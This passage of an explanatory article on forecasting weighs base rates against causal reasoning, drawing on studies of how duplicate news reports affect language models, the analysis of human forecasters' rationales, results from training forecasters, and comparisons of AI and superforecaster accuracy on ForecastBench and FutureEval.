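News searches often return copies of the same story. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% nearly duplicated an article at another outlet. The true share is higher, since many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

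The researchers then showed language models false claims about invented people and asked whether they were true. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. Microsoft's phi4 went from 21% to 90%. A note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story did not significantly change either model's acceptance rate.

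Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but too strongly. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, 76% after three copies, and none after three copies with the note. Three copies provide no more evidence than one, so the note should have brought the figure back to about 64%. Gemini apparently treated the note as a reason to discount the report entirely. These models are well behind the best current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any model.

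People make a related mistake when they treat agreement between overlapping sources as confirmation. Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to predict students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests, after telling them that every test predicted grades equally well. The participants were more confident when the two tests were highly correlated, even though correlated tests together give less information because their scores are likely to agree anyway.

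A harness can remove the copies before the model sees them. In a test with false claims inserted among 15,084 real articles, Metales and colleagues gave phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from around 60% to 9%, and it accepted only slightly fewer true ones. Rewritten copies are harder to catch. A detector that compares wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles a language model had rewritten. Comparing the names in the articles caught most of those rewrites, but only 17% of real articles that derived from a shared source.

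A forecaster can also discount overlapping evidence too much. Two journalists may rely on the same official, but one may also have seen a document. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much weight such partly dependent reports deserve. In its artificial problems, each report on a yes-or-no fact is right 65% of the time, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1.9. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source count for together, depending on how strongly their errors are correlated.

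| Correlation between the reports | Worth how many independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 (pure copies) | 1 | 1.9 |

Developers often put an instruction in the prompt to count each source once, which is right only in the table's bottom row. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four current models. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 problems, which raised their expected Brier score by 0.044. Applying the rule to perfect answers would raise the score by almost exactly that much, so the two models' answers without the instruction must have been nearly perfect. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction hurt about as much with independent reports as it helped with pure copies.

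The prompts in that experiment stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were, so the models only had to calculate. With real news, the hard part is finding out where a report came from. A harness should therefore prompt the model to trace each article to its origin and identify what the article adds, and apply the rule "count each source once" only to articles that add nothing.

### When causal reasoning should dominate

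Sometimes a mechanism should almost entirely determine the forecast, such as when whatever produced the past frequencies has changed. Suppose a new law makes any minister under criminal investigation step down. Earlier ministers could stay in office during an investigation, so their survival rate after a scandal no longer applies. The forecaster should instead estimate how likely prosecutors are to open a case within 90 days.

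Even then, part of the old rate still applies. Ministers will still fall ill and lose elections, and the 3.2% rate for windows without a scandal is a fair estimate of those risks. Combined with a 50% chance of an investigation, it gives a total of about 52%. A forecaster who claims the old rate is obsolete should be able to name what changed, such as this law. A general sense that politics has become rougher isn't enough. If it had, departures should have become more frequent in recent years, and the forecaster can check that by counting them.

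A scheduled or legal step can also nearly settle the outcome. Suppose the minister announces that she will resign on the first of next month. If such announcements come before 60% of departures but appear in only 0.1% of other windows, the likelihood ratio is 600. That raises a starting estimate of 4.8% to 97% and one of 17% to 99%, so the choice of reference class hardly matters. Bayes' rule still applies, but the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the starting rate. How often ministers go back on an announced resignation date now becomes a useful base rate. Similarly, if no competitions are scheduled this month, the history of swimming records is almost irrelevant to whether one will be broken.

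The remaining case is an event with no close precedent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability at all. Others reply that every event is unique in some respect, and that the answer depends on how one defines the reference class. In practice, a forecaster can often find precedents for the steps when there are none for the whole event, and can then use causal reasoning to list the steps and base rates to estimate each one. Few companies resemble OpenAI, but plenty have hired banks to prepare a stock market listing, and a forecaster can measure how long they then took to make their first filing.

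### When causal reasoning should yield

Stories with many uncertain steps deserve little weight. If the minister's fall requires an inquiry, a damaging finding, a revolt by the coalition partner, a decision by the prime minister and a willing successor, and each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 33% chance. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) discusses the underlying rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. People break this rule because a detailed story can seem more typical of the situation than a bare statement. A model should become less confident in its scenario as it adds detail.

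However, 33% is the probability that the minister leaves by one particular route, and there are others. Multiplying many steps can make a forecast too low if the forecaster forgets the other routes. The base rate is a useful check because it includes departures by every route, including those nobody thought of.

Other stories fit either outcome. When the prime minister declares full confidence in the minister, some commentators conclude that she is safe and others that she will have to go. If prime ministers say this in 30% of windows with a departure and 25% of windows without one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, and the probability of a departure rises from 4.8% to 5.7%. A forecaster can check for this by writing the opposite story from the same evidence. If that story is just as easy to write, the likelihood ratio is probably near 1.

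Vivid evidence is often common even when the event it seems to predict doesn't happen. Calls for the minister's resignation might precede 90% of departures but also occur in 60% of the windows without one. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.5, and the forecast would rise from 4.8% to 7%. The error can be larger when a rationale lists many such items. If a forecaster gave five pieces of evidence a ratio of 1.5 each when the correct ratio was 1, the forecast would rise from 4.8% to 28%.

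### The objection that this is false precision

Many analysts distrust numbers of this kind. The likelihood ratio of 5 comes from two figures that are usually guesses, so the result is usually a guess too. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) collects versions of this objection from foreign policy. In his textbook on intelligence, Mark Lowenthal warns that numerical probabilities suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. Others worry that numbers make analysts' overconfidence worse.

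Friedman and colleagues tested the objection on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made about world events between 2011 and 2015. They rounded the forecasts to a few levels, much as people do when they use words like "likely" instead of numbers, and scored them again. If the extra detail had been arbitrary, rounding would not have made the scores worse. The table shows how much rounding worsened the Brier scores on average, with the median in brackets.

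| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 31% (22%) | 562% (142%) |
| 3 levels | 12% (7%) | 236% (55%) |
| 7 levels | 2% (1%) | 40% (10%) |

The percentages for superforecasters are so large partly because their errors were tiny before rounding. Still, rounding lost real information, and it hurt the best forecasters disproportionately. The bottom row partly supports the sceptics. For the average forecaster, seven levels were nearly as good as exact percentages, so a difference between 20% and 22% may well be noise.

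The study supports making precise forecasts, but not necessarily explicit updating. The superforecasters used a flexible mix of methods, and the results don't show that they multiplied likelihood ratios. Researchers have begun to test language model agents that multiply these ratios explicitly.

The better argument for writing the ratio down is that it shows how much the forecast depends on a guess about how common scandal reports are. If they appear in 4% of quiet windows, the ratio is 10 and the forecast is 34%. If they appear in 16%, the ratio is 2.5 and the forecast is 11%. A forecaster can avoid false precision by reporting "20%, and somewhere between 11% and 34% depending on how common scandals are". Using vague words instead is no safer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy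 that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took that to mean the odds were good.

The sceptics are right that a long list of small, guessed adjustments is dangerous, as the example of the five worthless pieces of evidence shows. It is safer to use only a few ratios that clearly differ from 1.

### What the forecast should show its user

A user needs to see the reference class, its rate, and every adjustment with the reason for it. For the minister, that fits in a short table.

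| Step | Basis | Effect on the odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers in similar countries | 40 departures in 200 minister-years | Starting rate | 4.8% |
| Finance ministers in a coalition crisis | 6 departures in 20 crises, combined with the wide class | Replaces the starting rate | 17% |
| Scandal report | Estimate: in 80% of crisis windows with a departure, 50% of the others | × 1.6 | 25% |
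| Second article | Reprint of the first | × 1 | 25% |

The forecaster should also state what would change the forecast. If another newspaper published its own documents, with a likelihood ratio of 3, the probability would rise to 50%. A resignation letter with a date would raise it above 99%. If 60 days passed without further news and the minister was still in office, it would fall to about 9% for the remaining 30 days, assuming a constant risk.

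Finally, the forecaster should tell the user which figure is weakest. Here it is the 50% share of crisis windows that included a scandal when the minister stayed, because it is an estimate and ministers who stayed are easy to overlook. If the true share were 25%, the forecast would be 40%.

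## What human forecasters' written reasons show about the balance

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. Thousands of volunteers took part, and many wrote a few sentences to explain their probabilities. Since the outcomes are now known, researchers can check whether people who wrote about base rates were more accurate than people who wrote only about causes.

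### How often forecasters mention causes and frequencies

In March 2025, researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to score 55,463 of these rationales for sixty patterns of reasoning, which they call *Explanation Quality Markers*. They included only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question and left out any shorter than ten words. The model scored each pattern 0 if absent, 1 if the evidence for it was partial or mixed, and 2 if the evidence was clear.

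A rationale counts as *causal reasoning* if it names at least one driver of the outcome and uses it in the forecast. *Statistical reasoning* includes base rates, other data on past events, and simple models. The *statistical causal blend* requires both.

Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19%, so at most about a fifth combined the two. But half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer, and people leave things out of notes that short. On 20 December 2013, for example, one forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before the new year. The forecaster wrote that time was running out and that Kim Jong Un had not signalled any willingness to discuss nuclear weapons, but gave no frequency. The forecaster may still have known how rarely such talks resume within twelve days.

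### Which kinds of reasoning go with accuracy

Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues tested the use of comparison classes, also called reference classes, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*. One of their examples is a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in summer 2019. One forecaster wrote about Kim's need for attention, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

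The researchers trained a simple classifier on 200 examples to find rationales like the second one automatically. It is crude because it relies on words such as "average", "past" and "year". Its scores correlated at 0.52 with a human reader's ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Forecasters who used more comparison classes tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.18 among 485 paid forecasters in a 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the 2011–2015 tournament. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.32 means that in a random pair of forecasters, the one who uses more comparison classes is more accurate about 60% of the time.

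*Dialectical complexity*, the degree to which a rationale weighs conflicting considerations, predicted accuracy about as well, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Adding more reasons on the same side predicted accuracy less well. Its correlation in the 2019 tournament was 0.11, no higher than that of word count. Longer rationales tend to contain more comparison classes, but in both tournaments comparison classes predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

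The sixty markers' developers combined them into one score, choosing the weights on part of the data and testing them on the rest. The score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against the median of up to eleven earlier forecasts on the same question. For a forecaster's average over a season, the correlation was 0.51. The correlation for single forecasts is lower partly because of luck, since even a perfectly judged 10% forecast looks bad one time in ten.

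The table shows some of the weights. A positive weight means the pattern is associated with better accuracy when the other patterns are held constant, and a zero means the method dropped the pattern because it added nothing.

| Pattern | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The probability matches the reasons | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Uses the time left | 0.001 | 0.032 |
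| Statistical reasoning | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Statistical causal blend | 0 | 0 |
| Causal reasoning | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Inside view | 0 | −0.027 |
| Simplification bias | −0.005 | −0.036 |

In this table, "inside view" means analysing only the current case without considering past events, which is close to the opposite of statistical reasoning. If one of these two patterns has a large weight, the other has little left to add. The blend overlaps with both of its components in the same way. The table therefore doesn't show that base rates hardly matter or that causal reasoning does harm.

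Causal reasoning did not have a negative simple correlation with accuracy, and neither did any other analytical pattern. Its weight is negative only after the calculation accounts for other patterns, such as concrete detail and attention to timing. In an alternative calculation that kept all fifty of the patterns common enough to analyse, causal reasoning had the largest negative weight of any for forecasters, −0.065. Plausibly, naming a cause helps when it comes with specifics and a deadline, and helps little without them. But weights on overlapping patterns are unreliable. For single forecasts, "extreme confidence" has a weight of −0.019 and "inevitable or impossible" has a weight of +0.011, although the two describe similar language.

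Starting from a baseline and adjusting it upwards had a correlation of +0.15 with a forecaster's accuracy. The developers had expected forecasters who did this to do worse, because earlier research had linked upward adjustments to optimism. The baseline could be a teammate's forecast as well as a base rate, and people who name any baseline may simply be more careful. Still, the result is some evidence against a rule that forecasters should never go above the base rate.

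### Weak rationales are easier to recognise than strong ones

The combined score is much better at finding bad forecasts than at ranking good ones. When forecasts were sorted by score into nine equal groups, those in the lowest group had Brier scores 0.13 worse than the crowd median, while those in the third-lowest were only 0.04 worse. Above that, accuracy varied little with the score, improving by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

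For forecasters, accuracy kept rising further up the scale, but the biggest differences were again at the bottom. Where past accuracy was available, it predicted accuracy in the next season better than the markers did, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.55.

This limits how much the markers can improve a crowd forecast. Keeping only the ten forecasts with the best rationales out of thirty hardly improved the median, because a median already gives little influence to the outliers that a low score would remove. Choosing forecasters by their past accuracy, or by their average marker score, worked better. Scores for a language model's rationales may likewise be more useful for rejecting poor forecasts than for choosing the best one.

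People who read the rationales predicted accuracy less well than the markers did. In the tournament's last year, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 rationales without seeing the probabilities. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the markers. The raters were right to prefer facts and concrete detail, but they also favored longer rationales, though length was practically unrelated to accuracy, and they barely penalized extreme confidence.

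Human raters did better in a later experiment with different questions and instructions. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with single forecasts, compared with 0.16 for the markers, but the markers were still better at identifying accurate forecasters. Length again strongly influenced the ratings.

### Whether the written reason moved the forecast

GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, so it may have included the outcomes of the 2011–2015 questions. If the model gave higher marks to reasoning that pointed to the right answer, the correlations would be inflated. The later experiment is a good check on this because its questions resolved in summer 2025. The developers applied their old weights to 42,809 new rationales without refitting them, and the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters. So outcomes in the training data can't explain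 most of the original correlations.

A second problem is that GPT-4o's input included the probability as well as the rationale, and some markers depend on the probability. The pattern with the largest weight is whether the probability matches the reasons, so the combined score partly measures the probability itself. This pattern is still important in its own right. Nearly all rationales had it, and forecasters whose probabilities more often contradicted their reasons tended to be less accurate.

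A rationale can support a forecast without being how the forecaster reached it. Someone might settle on 10% after reading a headline and then look up a base rate that supports it. Forecasters' own reports don't settle how they reached their numbers. In the last year of the tournament, some of them could tick a box to report using a comparison class. Karvetski and colleagues found that these ticks correlated at only 0.29 with the classifier's scores, and that they predicted accuracy less well than the text did (0.15 against 0.33). The classifier also makes mistakes, which account for some of the disagreement.

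Citing base rates and forecasting well may also have a common cause. People who are numerate or spend more time on a question may do both, even if the base rates don't improve their forecasts. To find out whether base rates help, researchers need to change how people reason and see whether accuracy changes.

### Teaching base rates and causal drivers

Each year, the Good Judgment Project, a university team in the tournament, randomly assigned volunteers to a training course of less than an hour or to no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for people who worked alone.

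The project offered two courses in its first year, both of which covered common biases. One taught comparison classes, historical trends, averaging and statistical models. The other taught people to identify the main causal drivers, question their assumptions and imagine the best and worst cases. The project merged the courses in the second year and added lessons on political actors and institutions in the third.

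| Year | Course | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base rates and statistics | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenarios and causal drivers | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | Expanded course | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | Expanded course | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

(These scores use the original form of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. For yes-or-no questions it is twice the usual version.)

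The first year provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of the outside view and causal reasoning, and the two did about equally well. That is evidence against the idea that base rates help and causal analysis only misleads. But both courses warned about biases and dealt with probabilities, so the shared material may have produced much of the gain. There is also no good evidence that the two approaches help more together. The combined course did only slightly better than the separate ones, and it ran in a different year with different questions.

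In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. The label for comparison classes had the clearest link with accuracy. Explanations with that label averaged a score of 0.17, where lower is better, compared with 0.36 for explanations about powerful people and their preferences. Even after training, forecasters used the comparison-class label on only 580 of 6,714 explanations, and the label for powerful people on 1,506.

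The gap between 0.17 and 0.36 probably exaggerates the benefit of base rates, because people are more likely to cite a comparison class when a question has a long, regular history, and those questions may be easier. Similarly, explanations that reviewed past mistakes had by far the worst average score, 1.04, and Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because people review their mistakes after forecasting badly.

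The training may also have worked partly by getting people to update more often. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.90. The project averaged scores over all the days of a forecast, so updating as the outcome became clearer improved a forecaster's score. Based on Chang and colleagues' estimates, extra updating accounts for roughly a fifth of the improvement in the first and third years.

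Karvetski and colleagues estimate that working in a team improved accuracy about twice as much as training did, although each raised the classifier's comparison-class score by the same small amount, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Better use of base rates therefore can't be the only reason these methods work.

The markers' developers used the same random assignment to test how training affected people's reasoning. They compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who joined the tournament in its second, third or fourth year. Training led people to write longer rationales. Even when rationale length was adjusted for, training increased both statistical reasoning and the blend of statistical and causal reasoning. But the two groups were almost equally accurate, with average standardized scores of −0.12 and −0.13.

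This doesn't refute the earlier results. Chang and colleagues found smaller and less certain gains among newcomers than among returning forecasters. The newcomers' gains in those three years were 10%, 3% and 7%, none of them statistically significant on its own. The newer comparison also included people who had answered as few as ten questions, while Chang and colleagues required more than thirty, so its scores are noisier and it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

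## How accurately models forecast recurring data and one-off events

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as expert human forecasters on both ForecastBench and FutureEval. A year earlier they were clearly behind. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues projected from a linear trend that models would catch up in November 2026.

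It happened a little sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the best of them, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which leaves more room for a real difference, though too few questions have resolved so far to establish one.

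FutureEval compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professionals using a *head-to-head score*. For each question, the probability that the bots gave to the actual outcome is divided by the probability that the professionals gave to it. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the questions. A negative score means the professionals did better. The table shows the scores for each comparison so far, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The third column converts them into percentages.

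| Tournament | Bot team's score | Probability the bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

The bots' improvement after Q2 2025 is too large to be luck, but it is less certain that they matched the professionals in spring. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring gap, so the professionals could still have had a real lead of almost five points. The professionals also did better on 64% of that tournament's questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins on the questions where they did better.

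Only the best bots forecast this well. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Other observers have reached similar conclusions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks AI systems are close to human performance, though he didn't a year earlier. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against people. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters such bots. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

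### Why models may have caught up on data first

AI systems matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026. On market questions, Cassi's system first ranked above the superforecaster median around the end of June. This order fits the Forecasting Research Institute's view that market questions need more judgment, while forecasters can do well on dataset questions by looking things up, which suits language models.

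One dataset question from September 2025 illustrates the institute's point. It asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30-day period over the previous year. A forecaster can take many past 30-day periods, compare each with the average of the year before it, and count how often it was higher. If a few violent months pull the average up, most periods fall below it, and the base rate of Yes is under 50%. An election or a planned protest might justify an adjustment, but the forecast would still depend mostly on the count. A statistical program with no language model could make the same count, so a model could match the superforecasters on such questions without any causal reasoning.

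By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary board, which scores only dataset questions and ranks a system about ten days after its first forecasts. The institute considers these early rankings robust. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board in March, and three of them fell below by mid-April as more questions resolved.

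Market questions don't always test much judgment. One in the September 2025 round asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between 2 June and 30 September. The round began on 28 September, when nearly all of that period had passed, so a forecaster mainly had to look up the count. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives two more examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can mostly answer these from sports and climate records.

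Dominus found that half of all market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Traders had nearly settled those questions before the models received them. On average, entrants did best relative to the market when its price was near 50%. They may have better judgment on open questions, or their forecasts may just not be extreme enough on nearly settled ones. An entrant forecasting 15% when the price is 2% will usually score worse than the market, even if both are right that the event is unlikely.

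FutureEval separates questions by type of answer, not into dataset and market questions. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the average US petrol price in April, and lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions. That fits the idea that models are stronger on data. However, Wilson warns that these samples are small. The pattern was also reversed in Q2 2025, when the bots did worse on numeric questions than on yes-or-no questions.

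The order in which models caught up is weak evidence that they are better at base rates than at causal reasoning, because many market questions have good base rates and some dataset questions, like the one about McIntosh, depend on a scheduled event. A bigger problem is that the market score may not reflect the model's own forecast.

### How much of a market score comes from the price

GPT-4.5 had the best market score of any model in October 2025, although several newer models had joined by then. Bastani and colleagues found that it was copying the crowd prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and differed from them by a median of half a percentage point.

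ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same market questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Dominus used these runs to measure how much the price improves forecasts. Without it, the models typically scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, hardly better than always saying 50%. With it, they scored 68.1. These models can't search the news, and systems that can should depend less on the price. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.93, so whatever reasoning the baseline models added to it made their forecasts worse on average.

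Dominus calls a score of 70.93 the "copier line". As of 11 August, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored at or below it. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it, and Cassi's best entry scored 5.67 points above.

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters individually against the market, including entries that the leaderboard doesn't list. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. The correction is necessary because so many tests will produce a few apparent winners by luck. Before the correction, Cassi's entry and the superforecaster median stood out, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

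The test is harsher than that summary suggests. Dominus says it compares entrants with the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084). The correction for testing 527 entrants also makes it almost impossible to identify a single good system, because a lone winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001. The method redraws each entrant's questions 2,000 times to estimate p-values, so the lowest it can produce is 0.0005. The result is therefore strong evidence that most entrants are worse than the market, but weak evidence that none are better.

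Dominus argues that the tests for Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Without correction, their p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but more doubtful for Cassi, because the institute singled it out because of its high market score, and the August test probably includes many of the same questions. In any case, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is small, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

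Cassi's system openly uses the market price. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a late-2025 version that made its own forecast and then compared it with the price. If the two differed a lot, a language model reviewed the forecast and could adjust it. This version's Brier score was nearly 0.01 better than that of a version without the review. Cassi trailed the superforecasters by 0.017 at the time. It has since refined the system but kept the general design. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

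Using the market price is sensible for someone who only wants an accurate probability, because it summarizes what many traders know, usually including the base rate and the public news. A model that starts from the price and then raises its forecast because of yesterday's headline may therefore be counting the headline twice. To improve on the price, the model needs information that traders lack or a reason to think they have misjudged what they know.

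The Financial Times backtested one AI system on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024, with controls to prevent leakage. According to Good Judgment, the system did only as well as the market. In its rationale for the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool based on futures prices, as its "outside view". It had looked up what traders expected, but a reader might think it had counted past Fed decisions. Kokotajlo complained about this loose use of "outside view".

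### The dispute over the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, disputes that AI has caught up. It would lose business if clients believed a cheap program was just as good, but its objections deserve an answer, and the institute accepts some of them.

The main limitation of ForecastBench's comparison between models and humans is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when 39 superforecasters each forecast once. The newest models have answered none of the same questions. To compare them, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions also depends on only 57 resolved questions, yet it counts for as much in their overall score as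 their 521 resolved dataset questions.

It is unclear whether the old baseline favours the superforecasters or today's AI systems. ForecastBench scores market questions relative to the market, so if markets have become more accurate since 2024, the AI systems face a harder comparison than the superforecasters did. On dataset questions, the AI systems probably have the advantage. Good Judgment notes that the templates and data sources were new to the superforecasters in 2024, whereas developers can now study them and design systems for them.

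Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question on average, while even a basic client commission involves at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. These conditions probably reduced the superforecasters' accuracy, since Karvetski and colleagues found that teamwork improves it. The July result is therefore a comparison with good forecasters working quickly and mostly alone, and a well-run team might still be ahead.

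Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (November 2026) offers some evidence that the company's teams can beat a market. It compares forecasts for 16 US Senate races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a better Brier score than Polymarket (0.086 against 0.101), assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. But they were more confident than Polymarket about the Democrats in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, who all won. Races in the same election tend to swing together, so these four forecasts may amount to one good call about the national mood. The comparison included no AI system.

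FutureEval avoids several of these problems. Its professionals answer the same questions as the bots in the same week, and they can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bot team from results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through a lucky run on the questions it shares with the professionals. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots contains no crowd price, although a bot that searches the web may find one. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's tournaments as evidence that professionals were still well ahead, but Metaculus has since published spring and summer results that make that argument out of date.

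Most FutureEval questions resolve within a few months, so it shows little about long-range forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could use any news from those days. Still, the bots and professionals performed nearly equally in two consecutive tournaments while forecasting over the same period, which is better evidence than ForecastBench's comparison with human forecasts from 2024.

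The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. In its July report, the institute said that the results so far were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that they may shift as more questions resolve. The new round will replace the old baseline, but Good Judgment expects the same problems if the superforecasters again work alone and forecast only once.

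### What an overall score reveals about method

ForecastBench's overall score is the average of the dataset score and the market score, so very different systems can tie. For example, a system that scores 67 on dataset questions and 71 on market questions would tie at 69 with one that scores 62 and 76. The first system is good with data series but could have earned its market score by copying the market price. The second improves on the price considerably but handles data less well. The first system's developer would need to improve its market forecasts, while the second's would need to improve its dataset forecasts.

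The separate scores are more informative, but they don't show how a system weighed the evidence. A system that overreacts to news on some questions and ignores it on others may have the same market score as one that is slightly wrong on every question.

A very good Brier score rules out some systematic errors. If a system forecast 20% for events that happen 2% of the time, its score on those questions would be worse by 0.032 on average. That is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025, so a system that did this on most questions could not match the superforecasters overall. Smaller errors barely affect the score. Forecasting 5% when the true probability is 2% worsens it by only 0.0009 on average, even though the forecast is two and a half times the true risk.

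## Whether models give past frequencies too little weight

Small errors on rare events barely change the Brier score, so leaderboards can't show whether models neglect base rates. Researchers test this more directly by stating the base rate in the prompt, adding or removing news, or using simulated worlds where they can measure the true probability. Many of these tests used small or old models, so the results may not hold for the systems that now match expert forecasters.

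### When the prompt states the base rate

Early tests gave mixed results. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do, according to *CogBias* (2026). But *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 solved a problem about mammograms. The problem is so well known that the models may have learned the solution from their training text. When the researchers took the numbers out of the problem, both GPT models answered 10%, not far from the correct 7.7%. Google's Bard made the mistake people typically make and answered 80%, the share of cancers that the test detects.

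Newer models have no trouble reading a base rate. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models short scenarios that stated a base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, and every model repeated it. This was an easy test because nothing in the scenario competed with the stated rate. Shao and colleagues' problems were harder, but the best current models still combined the stated figures almost perfectly.

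Models can also compare frequencies they have to count themselves. In one task from *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt contained 13 statements about each of two groups, and 7 were positive for one group and 9 for the other. Across this task and a similar one about investments, models favoured the group with the higher share in seven of eight settings. The paper concludes only that models can use proportions when the amount of evidence is equal.

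Smaller models do worse when recent evidence competes with a long record. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) repeats an experiment in which people saw 40 values of a random series and predicted the next two. The long-run average of the series works like a base rate, and the latest value works like news. Each value keeps a fraction *ρ* of the previous value's distance from the average, plus noise. If the average is 0, the latest value is 10 and *ρ* is 0.2, the best forecast for the next value is 2. Someone who behaves as if *ρ* were 0.6 would predict 6. People in the original experiment overreacted to the latest value in this way, and the smaller models had a similar bias.

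### When the model has to supply the base rate itself

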